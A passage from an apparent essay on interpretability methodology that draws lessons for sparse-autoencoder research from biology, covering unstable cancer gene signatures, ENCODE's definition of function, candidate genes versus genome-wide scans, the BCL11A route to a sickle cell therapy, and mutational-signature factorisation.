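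Still, searching without a specific hypothesis made the mistake more likely. An algorithm that can choose among 15,000 values will find the ones that drifted most, whereas a team that measures one protein goes wrong only if that protein's signal drifted. Because nobody had identified the proteins, nobody could check the result by measuring them with a different technique. Baggerly and colleagues suggest that identifying some of them would have led to more reliable tests and perhaps to an explanation of the disease. Their own investigation relied on domain theory, since they had to know what a mass spectrometer can detect at 2.79.

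Researchers who compare latents on two sets of text face the same danger. If all the honest statements come from one website and all the deceptive ones from another, the latents that best separate them may reflect differences between the websites rather than honesty.

### Gene lists for breast cancer

In 2002 Laura van 't Veer and colleagues measured the activity of about 25,000 genes in breast tumours and picked the 70 genes whose activity best matched whether the cancer later spread. A follow-up study of 295 patients confirmed that this list predicted survival. Other groups produced their own lists, called signatures, which also predicted well but contained mostly different genes. *Integration of breast cancer gene signatures based on graph centrality* compares 94 signatures and finds that 58.6% of the genes appear in only one of them.

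The groups had studied different patients with different equipment, which might have explained the disagreement. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* by using only van 't Veer's data and method and varying which patients they included. They repeatedly drew 77 patients at random from the 96 available, allowing the same patient to be drawn more than once, and made a new list of 70 genes each time. On average, two such lists shared only about 12 genes.

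The lists were unstable because many genes were almost equally good at predicting survival. Of the 5,852 genes in the analysis, 1,234 were correlated with survival. The leading genes had correlations between 0.3 and 0.5, and using a different sample of patients typically changed a gene's correlation by about 0.1, enough to move it far up or down the ranking. Ein-Dor and colleagues also skipped the top 70 genes and built predictors from groups further down. Seven of these predictors worked as well as the original, including one that used the genes ranked 701 to 770.

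Gene lists from larger studies overlap more, but the overlap grows slowly. Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, calculated that two lists would typically share half their genes only if each came from several thousand patients. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled data from eight studies and found that lists based on 600 patients shared about 17% of their genes, although different lists based on only 300 patients already made the same prediction for up to 95% of patients. So a list can predict reliably and still be a poor guide to which genes matter, much as two SAEs can reconstruct activations equally well with different latents.

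Many cancer researchers nevertheless used signatures as evidence about causes. They started with a mechanism, such as wound healing or stem cell activity, and found the genes that responded to it in mice or cell cultures. If those genes predicted survival in patients, the researchers concluded that the mechanism was important in human cancer.

Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested that last step with three signatures that had no connection to cancer. One came from the blood cells of people who had laughed after a meal, and another from the brains of mice that had lost fights. All three predicted survival in the same group of 295 patients. Venet and colleagues then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random sets of the same number of genes. Eleven of the published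 signatures predicted survival less well than the median random set, and only 18 did better than 95% of the random sets. Over 90% of random sets with more than 100 genes were statistically significantly associated with survival.

The explanation is proliferation, the rate at which a tumour's cells divide. Patients whose tumours proliferate quickly tend to do worse, and dividing cells switch on thousands of genes. Venet and colleagues measured proliferation with an index of 131 genes whose activity in healthy tissues tracks that of PCNA, which encodes a protein involved in copying DNA. In the tumours, 58% of the genes they examined were correlated with this index, so a large random set is bound to contain many correlated genes.

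Each gene may carry only a faint signal, but combining genes amplifies it. Suppose that 100 genes each have a correlation of 0.2 with proliferation and otherwise vary independently. Proliferation then accounts for 0.2² = 0.04 of each gene's variance, and the other 0.96 is unrelated to it. Averaging the genes leaves the shared part intact and divides the unrelated variance by 100. The correlation between the average and proliferation is therefore

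0.2 / √(0.04 + 0.96/100) ≈ 0.9

which makes the average an excellent measure of proliferation, although no single gene in it is.

To check this explanation, Venet and colleagues subtracted from each gene the part of its activity that the index could predict. Most of the 47 signatures then lost nearly all their association with survival, though a few remained strong. When they shuffled the index among the patients before subtracting, the associations remained, so the loss was not just a result of the subtraction damaging the data. Removing the known cell-division genes from a signature, as some researchers had done, was not enough to remove the signal, because many other genes also carry it.

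Liu, Egan and Zacksenhaus (2013) had developed their own signature and had an interest in defending it. In *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, they argued that the three unrelated signatures were weak predictors and that Venet and colleagues had tried them on only one group of patients. They also objected that the test counted an association in either direction as a success, whereas a biological hypothesis specifies whether high activity should be good or bad for the patient. When Liu and colleagues tried the mouse signature on other patients, it predicted almost nothing.

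However, those patients all had HER2-positive tumours, whereas proliferation is mainly informative in tumours with oestrogen receptors. Venet and colleagues had also repeated their main comparison on a second large group of patients, where only about 30% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random sets. The objections therefore weaken the three striking examples more than the general result. Liu and colleagues themselves recommend comparing every new signature with random ones, and report that theirs ranked second, twelfth and second in three comparisons with 1,000 random signatures.

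A lack of hypotheses cannot explain this failure. The researchers who studied wound healing or stem cells tested a specific hypothesis, but they only checked whether their signature was associated with patients' outcomes, when they should have checked whether the association was stronger than for random genes. Van 't Veer's list came from a search with no such hypothesis, and it predicted how patients would fare, as intended. Hypotheses about single genes have fared badly too. For example, larger studies failed to confirm many "candidate genes" for common diseases.

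The studies lacked a random baseline, the same safeguard that exposed the weakness of SAE description scores. But a baseline does not supply the right explanation. Venet and colleagues stress that they showed only that proliferation accounts for most of what gene activity can predict about survival, not that it drives breast cancer. Researchers would have to intervene on a mechanism to separate its effect from that of proliferation.

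### How much of the genome is functional?

Only about 1% of human DNA codes for proteins, and biologists have long argued about how much of the rest does anything useful. The ENCODE Project set out to map every functional element. Across 147 cell types, it measured which stretches of DNA cells copy into RNA, where proteins attach, and how cells package the DNA. The ENCODE Project Consortium's *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (2012) assigned "biochemical functions" to 80% of the genome. Tom Gingeras, one of the project's senior scientists, went further in National Geographic's *ENCODE the rough guide to the human genome*, saying, "Almost every nucleotide is associated with a function of some sort or another".

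The 80% figure depended on how the consortium defined "functional". It counted every stretch of DNA that encoded a product or showed a "reproducible biochemical signature", such as an attached protein, in at least one type of cell. RNA copies alone covered 62% of the genome, mostly inside genes, where much of the copied sequence consists of introns that cells cut out and discard. Sites where the project found regulatory proteins attached covered 8.1%. By the consortium's strictest measure, which included only the short sequences that such proteins recognise or visibly protect, the total was 8.5%.

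According to *The Case for Junk DNA*, critics soon objected that this definition of function was extremely loose. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Likewise, a protein may stick to a stretch of DNA because the sequence happens to suit it, without affecting the cell. The critics wanted evidence that a sequence does something the organism needs.

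Evolution offers one way to look for function. Natural selection tends to remove mutations that damage important sequences, so these sequences change more slowly than other DNA. The consortium itself cited estimates that this kind of selection protects 3–8% of the genome. The mutation rate also limits how much of the genome can be critical. Scientific American's *Friction over Function* explains that so many mutations arise over time that humans would have died out if most of them did serious harm. Mathematical models based on this reasoning suggest that at least 85–90% of the genome is not critical to health, even if it is chemically active.

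Comparisons between species can miss DNA that became useful only recently. The consortium found signs of selection among sequences that only primates have, but only across large groups of sequences, so this could not establish the function of any particular sequence. It also tested some of the sequences it had predicted to be enhancers, which increase the activity of genes, and more than half worked in mice or fish. The map was therefore useful for finding candidates, however much of the genome is functional. In *ENCODE my own thoughts*, Birney (2012), the project's lead analyst, defended the 80% as a figure for "specific biochemical activity", which is much easier to defend than the claim that almost every nucleotide has a function.

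Sean Eddy, a genomics researcher who had helped plan ENCODE, thought the project was a success but that its publicity had misled people. In *The ENCODE project* (2013), he proposed putting random DNA into a human cell and running ENCODE's measurements on it as a control. Random DNA has not evolved to do anything, so if cells copied it into RNA and proteins attached to it, the amount of activity would show how much to expect from DNA with no function.

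That year, another team ran a small experiment of this kind. The Finch and Pea's *Finding function in the genome with a null hypothesis* (2013), written by a member of the team, reports that they tested 1,300 random sequences, made by scrambling genomic DNA, and found that most could alter the activity of a nearby gene. The team had also tested about 2,000 real sequences, and concluded that it is very difficult to tell functional DNA from the rest. The experiment covered only one kind of activity in short pieces of DNA, so it doesn't show how much of ENCODE's 80% would appear in a random genome. It also doesn't prove that real sequences are useless when they are no more active than random ones, because accidental activity can become useful through evolution.

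A random genome would have supplied the missing control, but ENCODE also needed domain theory, in this case about evolution and how cells regulate genes. A control can show how often proteins attach to DNA by chance. Researchers still need theory to decide whether an attachment that makes no difference to the organism should count as a function. A specific hypothesis about each stretch of DNA could not have replaced that theory. A laboratory that guessed in advance that a stretch was functional, and then treated an attached protein as proof, would have made the same mistake on a smaller scale.

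ENCODE kept collecting data in the same systematic way but later adopted a stricter standard for calling a sequence functional. Its 2020 report, *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, requires a biochemical activity to have a "mechanistic role" in regulating genes or the genome. Interpretability researchers need a similar standard for calling a latent a feature.

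## Where did hypothesis-free biology lead to an explanation?

A scan of the whole genome led biologists to a gene that nobody had suspected, and then to an explanation of how the body stops making fetal haemoglobin. Doctors now use that explanation to treat sickle cell disease. Before such scans were affordable, geneticists used theory to choose which genes to test, an approach that failed badly in research on depression.

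### Guessing the genes for depression

Studies of twins suggest that genetic differences account for about 37% of the variation in who develops depression. To find the genes responsible, researchers picked "candidate genes" whose role in the brain made them plausible causes. The favourite was SLC6A4, which encodes the protein that carries the chemical messenger serotonin back into nerve cells. A stretch of DNA near the start of this gene has a shorter and a longer version, which laboratories could easily tell apart.

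Early results were promising, but other groups often failed to repeat them. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues offered a reason. They reported that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with the short version of the gene, so a study that ignored stress could miss the gene's effect. By July 2018 other researchers had cited their paper more than 8,000 times. According to the review *The Genetics of Major Depression*, geneticists had tested almost 200 genes by 2013 but had few robust findings.

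In 2019 a team of geneticists tested the 18 most studied candidate genes for depression in samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. They published their analysis plan beforehand, measured depression in several ways, and looked for both effects that appear in everyone and effects that appear only under stress. Only one of the 16 variants they examined passed even a lenient threshold, and each copy of it was associated with symptom scores just 1.7% lower. None of the interactions with stress passed. As a group, the 18 genes were no more associated with depression than other genes.

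Defenders of candidate genes had argued that very large studies measure depression too crudely to detect such effects. But childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by about two-thirds in the same data, so the measurements were good enough to detect a real influence. The team also ran simulations that assigned half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports at random. Even then, they would almost certainly have detected effects large enough for the earlier studies to have found.

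The studies were also too small. In a review of 103 studies of genes and environments from the 2000s, the median sample was 345 people. The strongest variant in a large scan for depression raises the odds by only 4.4%. Even at the ordinary threshold for significance, a study needs about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Journals also favoured positive results. In the same review, 96% of new findings were significant, compared with 27% of attempts to repeat earlier ones. A small study with no theory behind it would have been just as unreliable.

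Still, the theory made things worse, because it gave researchers a reason to believe weak results and to keep defending a favourite gene by adding conditions when a replication failed. The 2019 results do not refute the idea that serotonin matters in depression, because a protein can be important in the brain even if the common variants of its gene barely affect how well it works. So knowing what the protein does was not enough to predict which genetic differences would matter.

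### How a genome scan works

A GWAS replaces the list of candidates with hundreds of thousands or millions of places where people commonly differ by one letter of DNA. At each place a person has zero, one or two copies of the less common letter. The researchers then fit the same simple equation for each variant in turn:

y = a + βg + e

Here y is a person's measurement, such as height, g is their number of copies of the variant, β is the average change in y for each copy, and e is everything else that affects y. If chance would rarely produce a β that far from zero, the variant is associated with the trait. For a yes-or-no trait such as a diagnosis, researchers use an equation for the odds instead.

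An association can also arise because of ancestry. Suppose a study combines people from two regions, and people in one region are taller because they eat better. Any variant that is more common in that region will be associated with height, even if it has no effect on height. This is the same problem as running all the cancer samples on one day and all the controls on another. Researchers deal with it by including measures of ancestry in the equation, but the correction is only as good as those measures.

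A scan of a million variants, like a search through a million latents, turns up many matches by chance, so the threshold for significance has to be strict. Geneticists estimate that common variants amount to roughly a million independent tests, so they divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by a million and accept only associations with a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. This keeps the chance of any false association in the whole scan to about 5%.

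A stricter threshold requires a larger sample. The number of people needed to detect a given effect is proportional to (t + 0.84)², where t is the number of standard errors that an estimate must exceed to pass the threshold, and adding 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing. Since t is 1.96 for the ordinary threshold and about 5.45 for the genome-wide one, the genome-wide threshold requires about five times as many people. Detecting the depression variant, which took 34,100 people at the ordinary threshold, therefore takes about 170,000. Geneticists formed large collaborations to reach such numbers, which also solved much of the small-sample problem that had undermined the candidate-gene studies.

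A variant that passes marks a region of the genome, called a locus. It may not be the variant that affects the trait, because people inherit neighbouring variants together. Bao, Cheng and Sankaran (2019), in *The genetics of human hematopoiesis and its disruption in disease*, estimate that 80–90% of loci from these scans are in DNA that does not code for proteins. Many variants there change how active some gene is, but the scan does not show which gene, or in which cells. Researchers therefore need other methods to get from a list of loci to an explanation of the trait.

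### An unexpected gene for fetal haemoglobin

People with sickle cell disease have a one-letter change in the gene for β-globin, part of the haemoglobin that carries oxygen in adult blood. When oxygen is low, the altered haemoglobin sticks together in fibres and bends red blood cells into crescents. These cells can block blood vessels and cause attacks of severe pain known as vaso-occlusive crises.

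Before birth, people make fetal haemoglobin, which contains γ-globin instead of β-globin. In 1948 Janet Watson suggested that newborns with sickle cell disease have no symptoms because fetal haemoglobin protects them. *The Journey of Gene Therapy in Sickle Cell Disease* (Tardif, Saby and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence that supported her idea, which is that most people who inherit both the disease and a condition that keeps their fetal haemoglobin high for life have few or no symptoms. Turning fetal haemoglobin back on was therefore an obvious aim long before anyone scanned a genome, but biologists spent decades looking for what turns it off.

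The scan that found the answer, published in 2007, was very small. The review *Genomic approaches to identifying targets for treating β hemoglobinopathies* describes how researchers chose 179 healthy people from a British twin registry, all in the top or bottom 5% for the number of red cells containing fetal haemoglobin, because comparing extremes makes a strong effect easier to see. Three regions of the genome stood out. Geneticists already knew about two from family studies, but the third, which the review calls "totally unexpected", contained the gene BCL11A.

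Biologists had studied BCL11A for its role in the immune system's B cells and in brain development. As Bao and colleagues note, nobody had linked it to haemoglobin, so there would have been no reason to include it in a list of candidate genes. *Genome-wide association study shows BCL11A associated with persistent fetal hemoglobin* (2008) soon confirmed the association in a larger scan of 362,129 variants in 4,305 Sardinians, with a p-value below 10⁻³⁵ for a variant in BCL11A. Much later, *The genetic dissection of fetal haemoglobin persistence in sickle cell disease* found the gene again among 1,006 Nigerian patients. An artefact of one laboratory or population would be unlikely to recur like this.

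### From the gene to a mechanism

The scans had found a correlation, but they had not shown whether BCL11A was the right gene in the region, or whether it raised or lowered fetal haemoglobin. *Human fetal hemoglobin expression is regulated by the developmental stage-specific repressor BCL11A* (2008) reported experiments on both questions. People with the variant for high fetal haemoglobin had less BCL11A activity. When the researchers reduced the gene's activity in adult red-cell precursors, the cells began making a lot of fetal haemoglobin. They also found the BCL11A protein attached to DNA at several places among the globin genes, which suggested that it acts on them directly.

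Cells in a dish might not behave like cells in a body, so Stuart Orkin's team inactivated BCL11A in mice engineered to have sickle cell disease. The mice could still produce red cells, and they made enough fetal haemoglobin to correct the damage to their blood and organs. HHMI (2011), the research institute that employed Orkin, reported his view that up to a dozen factors influence fetal haemoglobin, but the experiment showed that interfering with one of them was enough to reverse the disease.

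Patients could not simply lose the gene, because they need it in their neurons and B cells. *An erythroid enhancer of BCL11A subject to genetic variation determines fetal hemoglobin* (2013) places the variants in a non-coding stretch within the gene that carries the chemical marks of an enhancer. One common variant disrupts a short sequence where regulatory proteins bind, so fewer of them attach, BCL11A becomes slightly less active, and fetal haemoglobin rises. Tests in animals showed that the enhancer works only in certain cells and at certain stages of development. Damaging it in red-cell precursors would therefore lower BCL11A there without affecting it elsewhere in the body.

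This is a mechanism by the standards of molecular biology. Regulatory proteins attach to the enhancer and increase BCL11A's activity in adult red-cell precursors, and the BCL11A protein shuts down production of γ-globin. Some steps are still unclear, and the account covers only one switch in one type of cell, but it was good enough to predict the effect of cutting the enhancer in a patient.

### Testing the mechanism in patients

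The treatment, exagamglogene autotemcel (exa-cel), does that. Doctors collect a patient's blood-forming stem cells, and a laboratory cuts the enhancer with the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9. The cells repair the cut imperfectly, which leaves the enhancer damaged. The patient then has chemotherapy to clear the remaining stem cells and receives the edited ones.

Blann and Dunn (2026), in *The Molecular Pathology of Non-Malignant Haematological Disease*, report results for the first two patients. More than a year after treatment, haemoglobin had risen from 72 to 120 grams per litre of blood in a patient with sickle cell disease, and from 90 to 141 in a patient with β-thalassaemia, a disease in which people make too little β-globin.

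The main trial in sickle cell disease, *Exagamglogene Autotemcel for Severe Sickle Cell Disease* (2024), enrolled people aged 12 to 35 who had had at least two severe crises in each of the previous two years. According to AABB's *Gene Therapy Prevents Vaso-Occlusive Crises in Patients With SCD* (2024), 44 patients took part, and 30 had been followed for long enough to evaluate. Of those, 29 went at least 12 months in a row without a crisis, and all 30 went at least that long without being hospitalized for one.

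Counting a patient as a success after one year without crises is lenient, since crises can occur before or after that year. *Clinical data comparison for FDA-approved gene therapies in sickle cell disease* also reports that, by a stricter measure, 37 of 43 patients had no crises throughout their follow-up. The trial had no control group. But these patients had been having severe crises every year, and about 44% of their haemoglobin was now the fetal form, as expected from the mechanism. Both changes would be hard to explain by chance. The US Food and Drug Administration approved exa-cel in December 2023 for patients aged 12 and over with recurrent crises, according to *The Italian breakthrough in CRISPR trials for rare diseases*.

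The common variant and the edited enhancer both change fetal haemoglobin in the same direction. The variant makes only a modest difference to BCL11A, so it shows what happens within the normal range, while the edit shows how much the enhancer can do. The experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet's code-error latent had only the second kind of evidence. The comparison also shows that a part can look unimportant merely because it varies little, so researchers who rank latents by how strongly their ordinary activity correlates with a behaviour could overlook an important one.

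### What the scan did not supply

Only the scan was hypothesis-free. It tested BCL11A in the same way as every other place in the genome, although Ratti would call that testing many hypotheses at once. The choice of trait relied on decades of domain theory. The researchers chose fetal haemoglobin because doctors knew that it eases sickle cell disease, and because laboratories can measure it reliably. Scanning for the severity of the disease would have been much harder, because infections, medical care and other genes also affect how ill a patient becomes.

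After the scan, researchers worked from specific hypotheses: that BCL11A suppresses fetal haemoglobin, that removing it would help a sick animal, and that the variants act through an enhancer. They needed to know what enhancers look like and how to alter one gene in one kind of cell. This case supports the modest thesis better than any of the language-model cases, because researchers found the crucial part without guessing it and then built an explanation that survived experiments in cells, animals and people. It does not support the idea that a scan alone could have produced the explanation.

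Fetal haemoglobin was also a lucky choice. Tardif and colleagues report that three loci account for up to half of the heritable variation in its level, which is unusual for a genome scan. The trait is the amount of one protein in one type of cell, so few steps separate it from the genes that control it. Genes affect depression through many more steps. Scans for depression have found dozens to hundreds of loci, according to *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, and each has a very small effect. The scans avoided the false leads of the candidate-gene era, but they have not produced an explanation like the one for fetal haemoglobin.

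### Thousands of small effects

Larger scans usually find more loci with weaker effects. Bao and colleagues' example is the average size of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot. In 2009 a scan found one locus, which accounted for about 1.5% of the variation between people. Seven years later, a scan with more than ten times as many people found 294 loci, which together accounted for about 30%. Prediction improved greatly, but researchers then had 294 loci to explain instead of one.

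The extreme case is height. In 2022, Loïc Yengo and colleagues combined data on 5.4 million people and found 12,111 independent variants associated with height. These explained about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, and the regions around them covered about a fifth of the genome. The variants were clustered, and regions with many of them tended to contain genes already known to affect growth. Even so, nobody could follow an explanation with 12,111 separate parts.

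In 2017 Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed an explanation for results like this, the "omnigenic" model. They suggested that a modest number of "core" genes affect a disease directly, but that genes in a cell are so interconnected that nearly every gene active in the relevant cells affects the core ones a little. Suppose that ten core genes each explain 1% of the variation in disease risk, and 10,000 other genes each explain 0.005%. Together the core genes explain 10% and the others 50%. A large enough scan would mostly find the other genes. Each would be a real cause of the disease, but researchers would learn almost nothing from it about how the disease works.

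Naomi Wray and colleagues replied in 2018 that this picture is still too simple. They accepted that very many genes contribute to common diseases, but doubted that each disease has a small set of core genes, and argued that researchers should not design their studies around finding one. People with the same diagnosis may have become ill in different ways, in which case dividing patients into groups may help more than dividing genes into core and peripheral ones. If core genes do exist, researchers who want to get from a scan to a mechanism need a way to pick them out from a long list of true associations. Otherwise, some traits may have no short explanation.

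BCL11A looks like a core gene for fetal haemoglobin, but few other associations have led that far. A 2022 systematic review by Ammar Alsheikh and colleagues found 309 non-coding variants from genome scans that researchers had backed up with laboratory experiments, when scans had reported hundreds of thousands of associations. These numbers do not give an exact success rate, because many of the associations overlap and the review probably missed some experiments. Showing that a variant alters a gene's activity was also only one step in the work on BCL11A.

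Slow, expensive experiments explain part of the shortfall. Sixteen years passed between the first scan for fetal haemoglobin and the approval of exa-cel, whereas an interpretability researcher can change a latent and see the result almost at once. But faster experiments help only if the behaviour depends mainly on a few parts, as fetal haemoglobin does. If a language model's tendency to deceive depends on thousands of latents, as height depends on thousands of genetic variants, researchers could confirm the effect of each one and still have no mechanism a person could follow.

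## What do mutational signatures in cancer show about dictionary learning?

An SAE divides data into parts without a chosen trait to explain, unlike a genome-wide association study. Biology's closest counterpart is the study of mutational signatures, in which an algorithm splits the mutations in many tumours into recurring patterns and biologists then look for the cause of each pattern. They have worked this way since 2012 and can test many of the proposed causes in a laboratory.

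### Splitting up a tumour's mutations

Cells collect mutations throughout life. Most of the mutations in a tumour did not help to start the cancer, but together they form a record of what damaged the DNA and how well the cell repaired it. Biologists knew before they could sequence whole genomes that tobacco smoke tends to change the DNA letter G to T, and that ultraviolet light tends to change C to T where the C is next to another C or a T. But the early studies looked at a few cancer genes and usually had only one mutation from each patient, so if several causes had been at work, researchers saw their combined effects.

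Whole-genome sequencing reveals thousands of mutations per tumour, which researchers sort into 96 types. C always pairs with G on the opposite strand of DNA, and A with T, so a change from G to T on one strand is also a change from C to A on the other. This reduces the twelve possible substitutions to six. Researchers also record the letter on each side of the mutation, because many kinds of damage occur mainly next to certain letters. With four possible letters before the mutation and four after it, there are 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 types, and each tumour is represented by a list of 96 counts.

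The algorithm then looks for two tables whose product is as close as possible to the table of counts. In the notation of Islam, Díaz-Gay and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering novel mutational signatures by de novo extraction with SigProfilerExtractor*,

M ≈ SA

where M has one column of counts for each tumour. Each column of S is a signature, a list of 96 probabilities that add up to 1. The numbers in A, called activities, are how many mutations each signature contributed to each tumour. The usual method is non-negative matrix factorisation, which Jonas and Kording also tried on their computer chip. It starts with random numbers in S and A and adjusts them repeatedly to bring SA closer to M. It allows no negative numbers, because nothing can cause fewer than zero mutations.

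In *Deciphering Signatures of Mutational Processes Operative in Human Cancer*, Alexandrov, Nik-Zainal and colleagues (2013) compare the task to separating the conversations at a party using recordings from several microphones. Each microphone picks up every conversation, but at a different loudness. Similarly, each tumour contains a different mixture of the same few mutational processes, and the differences between the mixtures make it possible to separate the processes.

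An SAE has a part that corresponds to each of these tables:

| | Mutational signatures | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 96 counts for each tumour | An activation for each token |
| Dictionary | Signatures (S) | Latents' directions (D) |
| Amounts | Activities (A) | Latents' values (z) |
| Main restriction | No negative numbers | Few latents active at once |
| Size of dictionary | Fewer signatures than mutation types | Usually more latents than dimensions |

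The difference in the last row makes the biologists' task easier. They look for a handful to a few dozen signatures in lists of 96 numbers, so they do not have to deal with superposition.

### The first 21 tumours

Nik-Zainal, Alexandrov and colleagues (2012) were the first to use the method on whole cancer genomes, in *Mutational Processes Molding the Genomes of 21 Breast Cancers*. They found 183,916 substitutions in the 21 tumours and estimated that five signatures, which they named A to E, had produced them.

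Signature A consisted mainly of changes from C to T where the next letter was G. Chemists could already explain this. Cells attach a small chemical group to many of these Cs, and a C with this group easily turns into a T. As expected, these mutations were much more common in the parts of the genome where most such Cs carry the group. Signature B consisted of changes to a C that followed a T. Nik-Zainal and colleagues suggested that it came from the APOBEC enzymes, some of which defend cells against viruses by altering Cs, especially those that follow a T. They did not know what had caused the other three signatures.

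One result suggested that the signatures reflected real biology. Nine of the patients had inherited a faulty copy of BRCA1 or BRCA2, genes that cells need to repair broken DNA. The algorithm's input did not include this information. Yet when the researchers grouped the tumours by their mixtures of signatures, the tumours from all nine patients fell into the same group, mostly because they had a lot of signature D and little of signature A.

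The algorithm also found a pattern caused by sequencing errors, in which T appeared to change to G after another G. The researchers checked these apparent mutations with a different sequencing technology and did not find them. The first machine had been misreading Ts that followed a run of Gs. Non-negative matrix factorisation cannot determine whether a pattern comes from the cell or the sequencing machine. The ovarian cancer researchers had no comparable check on their blood test.

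The prior choice of which properties of a mutation to count also limits what the algorithm can find. The 96 counts leave out where in the genome each mutation lies, so the factorisation could not have revealed the dense clusters of mutations that Nik-Zainal and colleagues found in 13 of the 21 tumours by plotting the distance from each mutation to the next. They named this clustering kataegis.

A year later, the same group reanalysed the 21 tumours with a stricter way of choosing the number of signatures. Alexandrov and colleagues ran the factorisation many times on slightly altered copies of the data and accepted only signatures that appeared consistently. On artificial data from ten known processes, this procedure found the correct number of signatures and recovered them almost exactly. On the breast cancers it found four, because most of signature C had merged with the similar signature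 D. They concluded that 21 genomes were too few to identify the fifth signature accurately.

### When a wrong dictionary fits perfectly

More mutations from the same tumours would not necessarily have helped. Suppose there are only three types of mutation, and that two processes cause them in these proportions:

P = (0.8, 0.2, 0)

Q = (0, 0.2, 0.8)

Two tumours have 1,000 mutations each. In the first, P caused 700 and Q caused 300, so the counts are (560, 200, 240). In the second, P caused 300 and Q caused 700, so the counts are (240, 200, 560). The true signatures reproduce both sets of counts exactly. A dictionary made of the tumours' own profiles, (0.56, 0.20, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.20, 0.56), also reproduces them exactly, but it attributes all 1,000 mutations in each tumour to a single signature.

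The wrong dictionary is also sparser, since it uses one signature per tumour instead of two. An SAE's L1 penalty would be lower with it too. If every direction has length 1, as in most SAEs, the latents' values for each tumour add up to about 641 with the wrong dictionary and about 825 with the true one. More data from tumours with the same two mixtures would not change this. SAEs have the same identifiability problem.

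A tumour in which P acted alone would determine P's signature. Its counts would be (800, 200, 0). To produce them, the wrong dictionary would have to combine 1,750 mutations from its first signature with −750 from its second, which is impossible. A tumour in which Q acted alone would determine Q's signature, and P and Q would then be the only pair of signatures that fits all four tumours. If P had caused only 95% of the mutations in the third tumour, a narrow range of answers would remain. The example is also unusually simple because neither process causes all three types of mutation. When both processes cause every type, more than one pair of signatures can fit, even with tumours in which each process acted alone.

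One process dominates some real tumours. Ultraviolet light causes most of the mutations in many skin cancers, and signature B accounts for the great majority in some breast cancers. Alexandrov and colleagues therefore suggest combining cancer types in which the processes act in different proportions, though they warn that including more types may also add processes to separate. In their simulations, 100 genomes were enough to recover 15 signatures, but 20 required at least 200. Signatures that accounted for less than 5% of the mutations were hard to recover.

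SAE researchers can use the same remedy if they know what to look for. Instead of pure tumours, they can use texts in which one feature appears without the features that usually occur with it. The tree without a sidewalk served this purpose in the atomic theory of Peng and colleagues. A biologist can often tell from a patient's history that one process is likely to dominate, but nobody has a comparable history for a feature they have not yet discovered.

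### A catalogue that keeps changing

COSMIC, a public database of cancer mutations, listed 30 signatures in 2015. In 2019 it increased the number for single-letter substitutions to 49, after an analysis of about 85 million mutations from almost 24,000 tumours. It has since added more, and COSMIC's *Mutational Signatures* (2026) describes the current catalogue as neither exhaustive nor final.

Some signatures split as the data grew, much as latents split in larger SAEs. The signature of ultraviolet light, SBS7 (SBS stands for single-base substitution), became four. Two consist mainly of C-to-T changes, one after a T and the other after a C. The other two consist mainly of changes from T, to A in one and to C in the other. This split is chemically plausible because ultraviolet light damages DNA in more than one way and cells make different mistakes when they copy the damage. SBS40, an almost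 featureless signature with no known cause, has also split into three, but biologists had much less evidence outside the mathematics to check that division against.

The bowel cancer study *Geographic and age variations in mutational processes in colorectal cancer* (Díaz-Gay, dos Santos and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it can be to distinguish a single process from a mixture. SBS41, an entry in the catalogue, turned out to be largely a mixture of SBS93 (about 63%), which was unknown when SBS41 was added, and a cleaner version of SBS41 itself (19%). The researchers also found a pattern, SBS_D, that they could rebuild fairly well from four known signatures. Because no other group of patients had yet shown it, they cautiously treated it as a mixture.

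That seems to have been a mistake. In August 2026, Mariya Kazachkova and colleagues reported that SBS_D is a distinct process after all, and it is now in the catalogue as SBS111, though its cause is still unknown. The 96 counts fitted both answers, so researchers needed other evidence to decide between them. According to AZoLifeSciences' *Study Reveals Hidden Mutational Process in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), they relied on when the mutations arose, where they lie in the genome, and whether the pattern recurs in patients from other countries.

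Different methods also give different catalogues. In *Learning mutational signatures and their multidimensional genomic properties with TensorSignatures*, one method found 20 signatures in 2,778 genomes and another found 22, with 14 similar between the two sets. Islam and colleagues tested 14 programs on artificial genomes with known signatures. Most did well with five signatures or fewer. With 25 or more, as is typical for most types of cancer, every program scored below 0.8 out of 1 except the researchers' own, which scored about 0.9. They designed both the test and the winning program, and even they report some errors in the hardest cases.

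Researchers then have to decide whether a new pattern matches a known signature. *Computational tools to detect signatures of mutational processes in DNA from tumours* (Omichessan, Severi and Perduca, 2019) notes that some studies accept a cosine similarity of 0.75 while others require 0.80, and that a pattern can be almost equally close to two signatures. It describes signatures as a useful mathematical construct whose biological meaning may be ambiguous.

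Researchers use domain theory to reduce the ambiguity. When Díaz-Gay and colleagues compared their patterns with the catalogue, they excluded the signatures of ultraviolet light and of several cancer treatments, because sunlight does not reach the bowel and the patients had not been treated. Otherwise the software could have attributed some of a bowel tumour's mutations to ultraviolet light. The team also repeated the analysis with a second method, which closely reproduced 15 of their 16 patterns.

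### From a pattern to a cause

The signatures that were easiest to explain matched damage biologists already understood, such as damage from tobacco and ultraviolet light. These matches helped show that the method works, but they did not reveal new causes.

Kucab, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *A Compendium of Mutational Signatures of Environmental Agents*, started with known or suspected causes of cancer, exposing human stem cells to 79 chemicals and other agents. Each cell acquires its own mutations, which are hard to detect in a mixed sample, so the researchers grew colonies from single treated cells and sequenced 324 of the colonies. After subtracting the pattern found in untreated cells, they identified a substitution signature for 41 of the agents.

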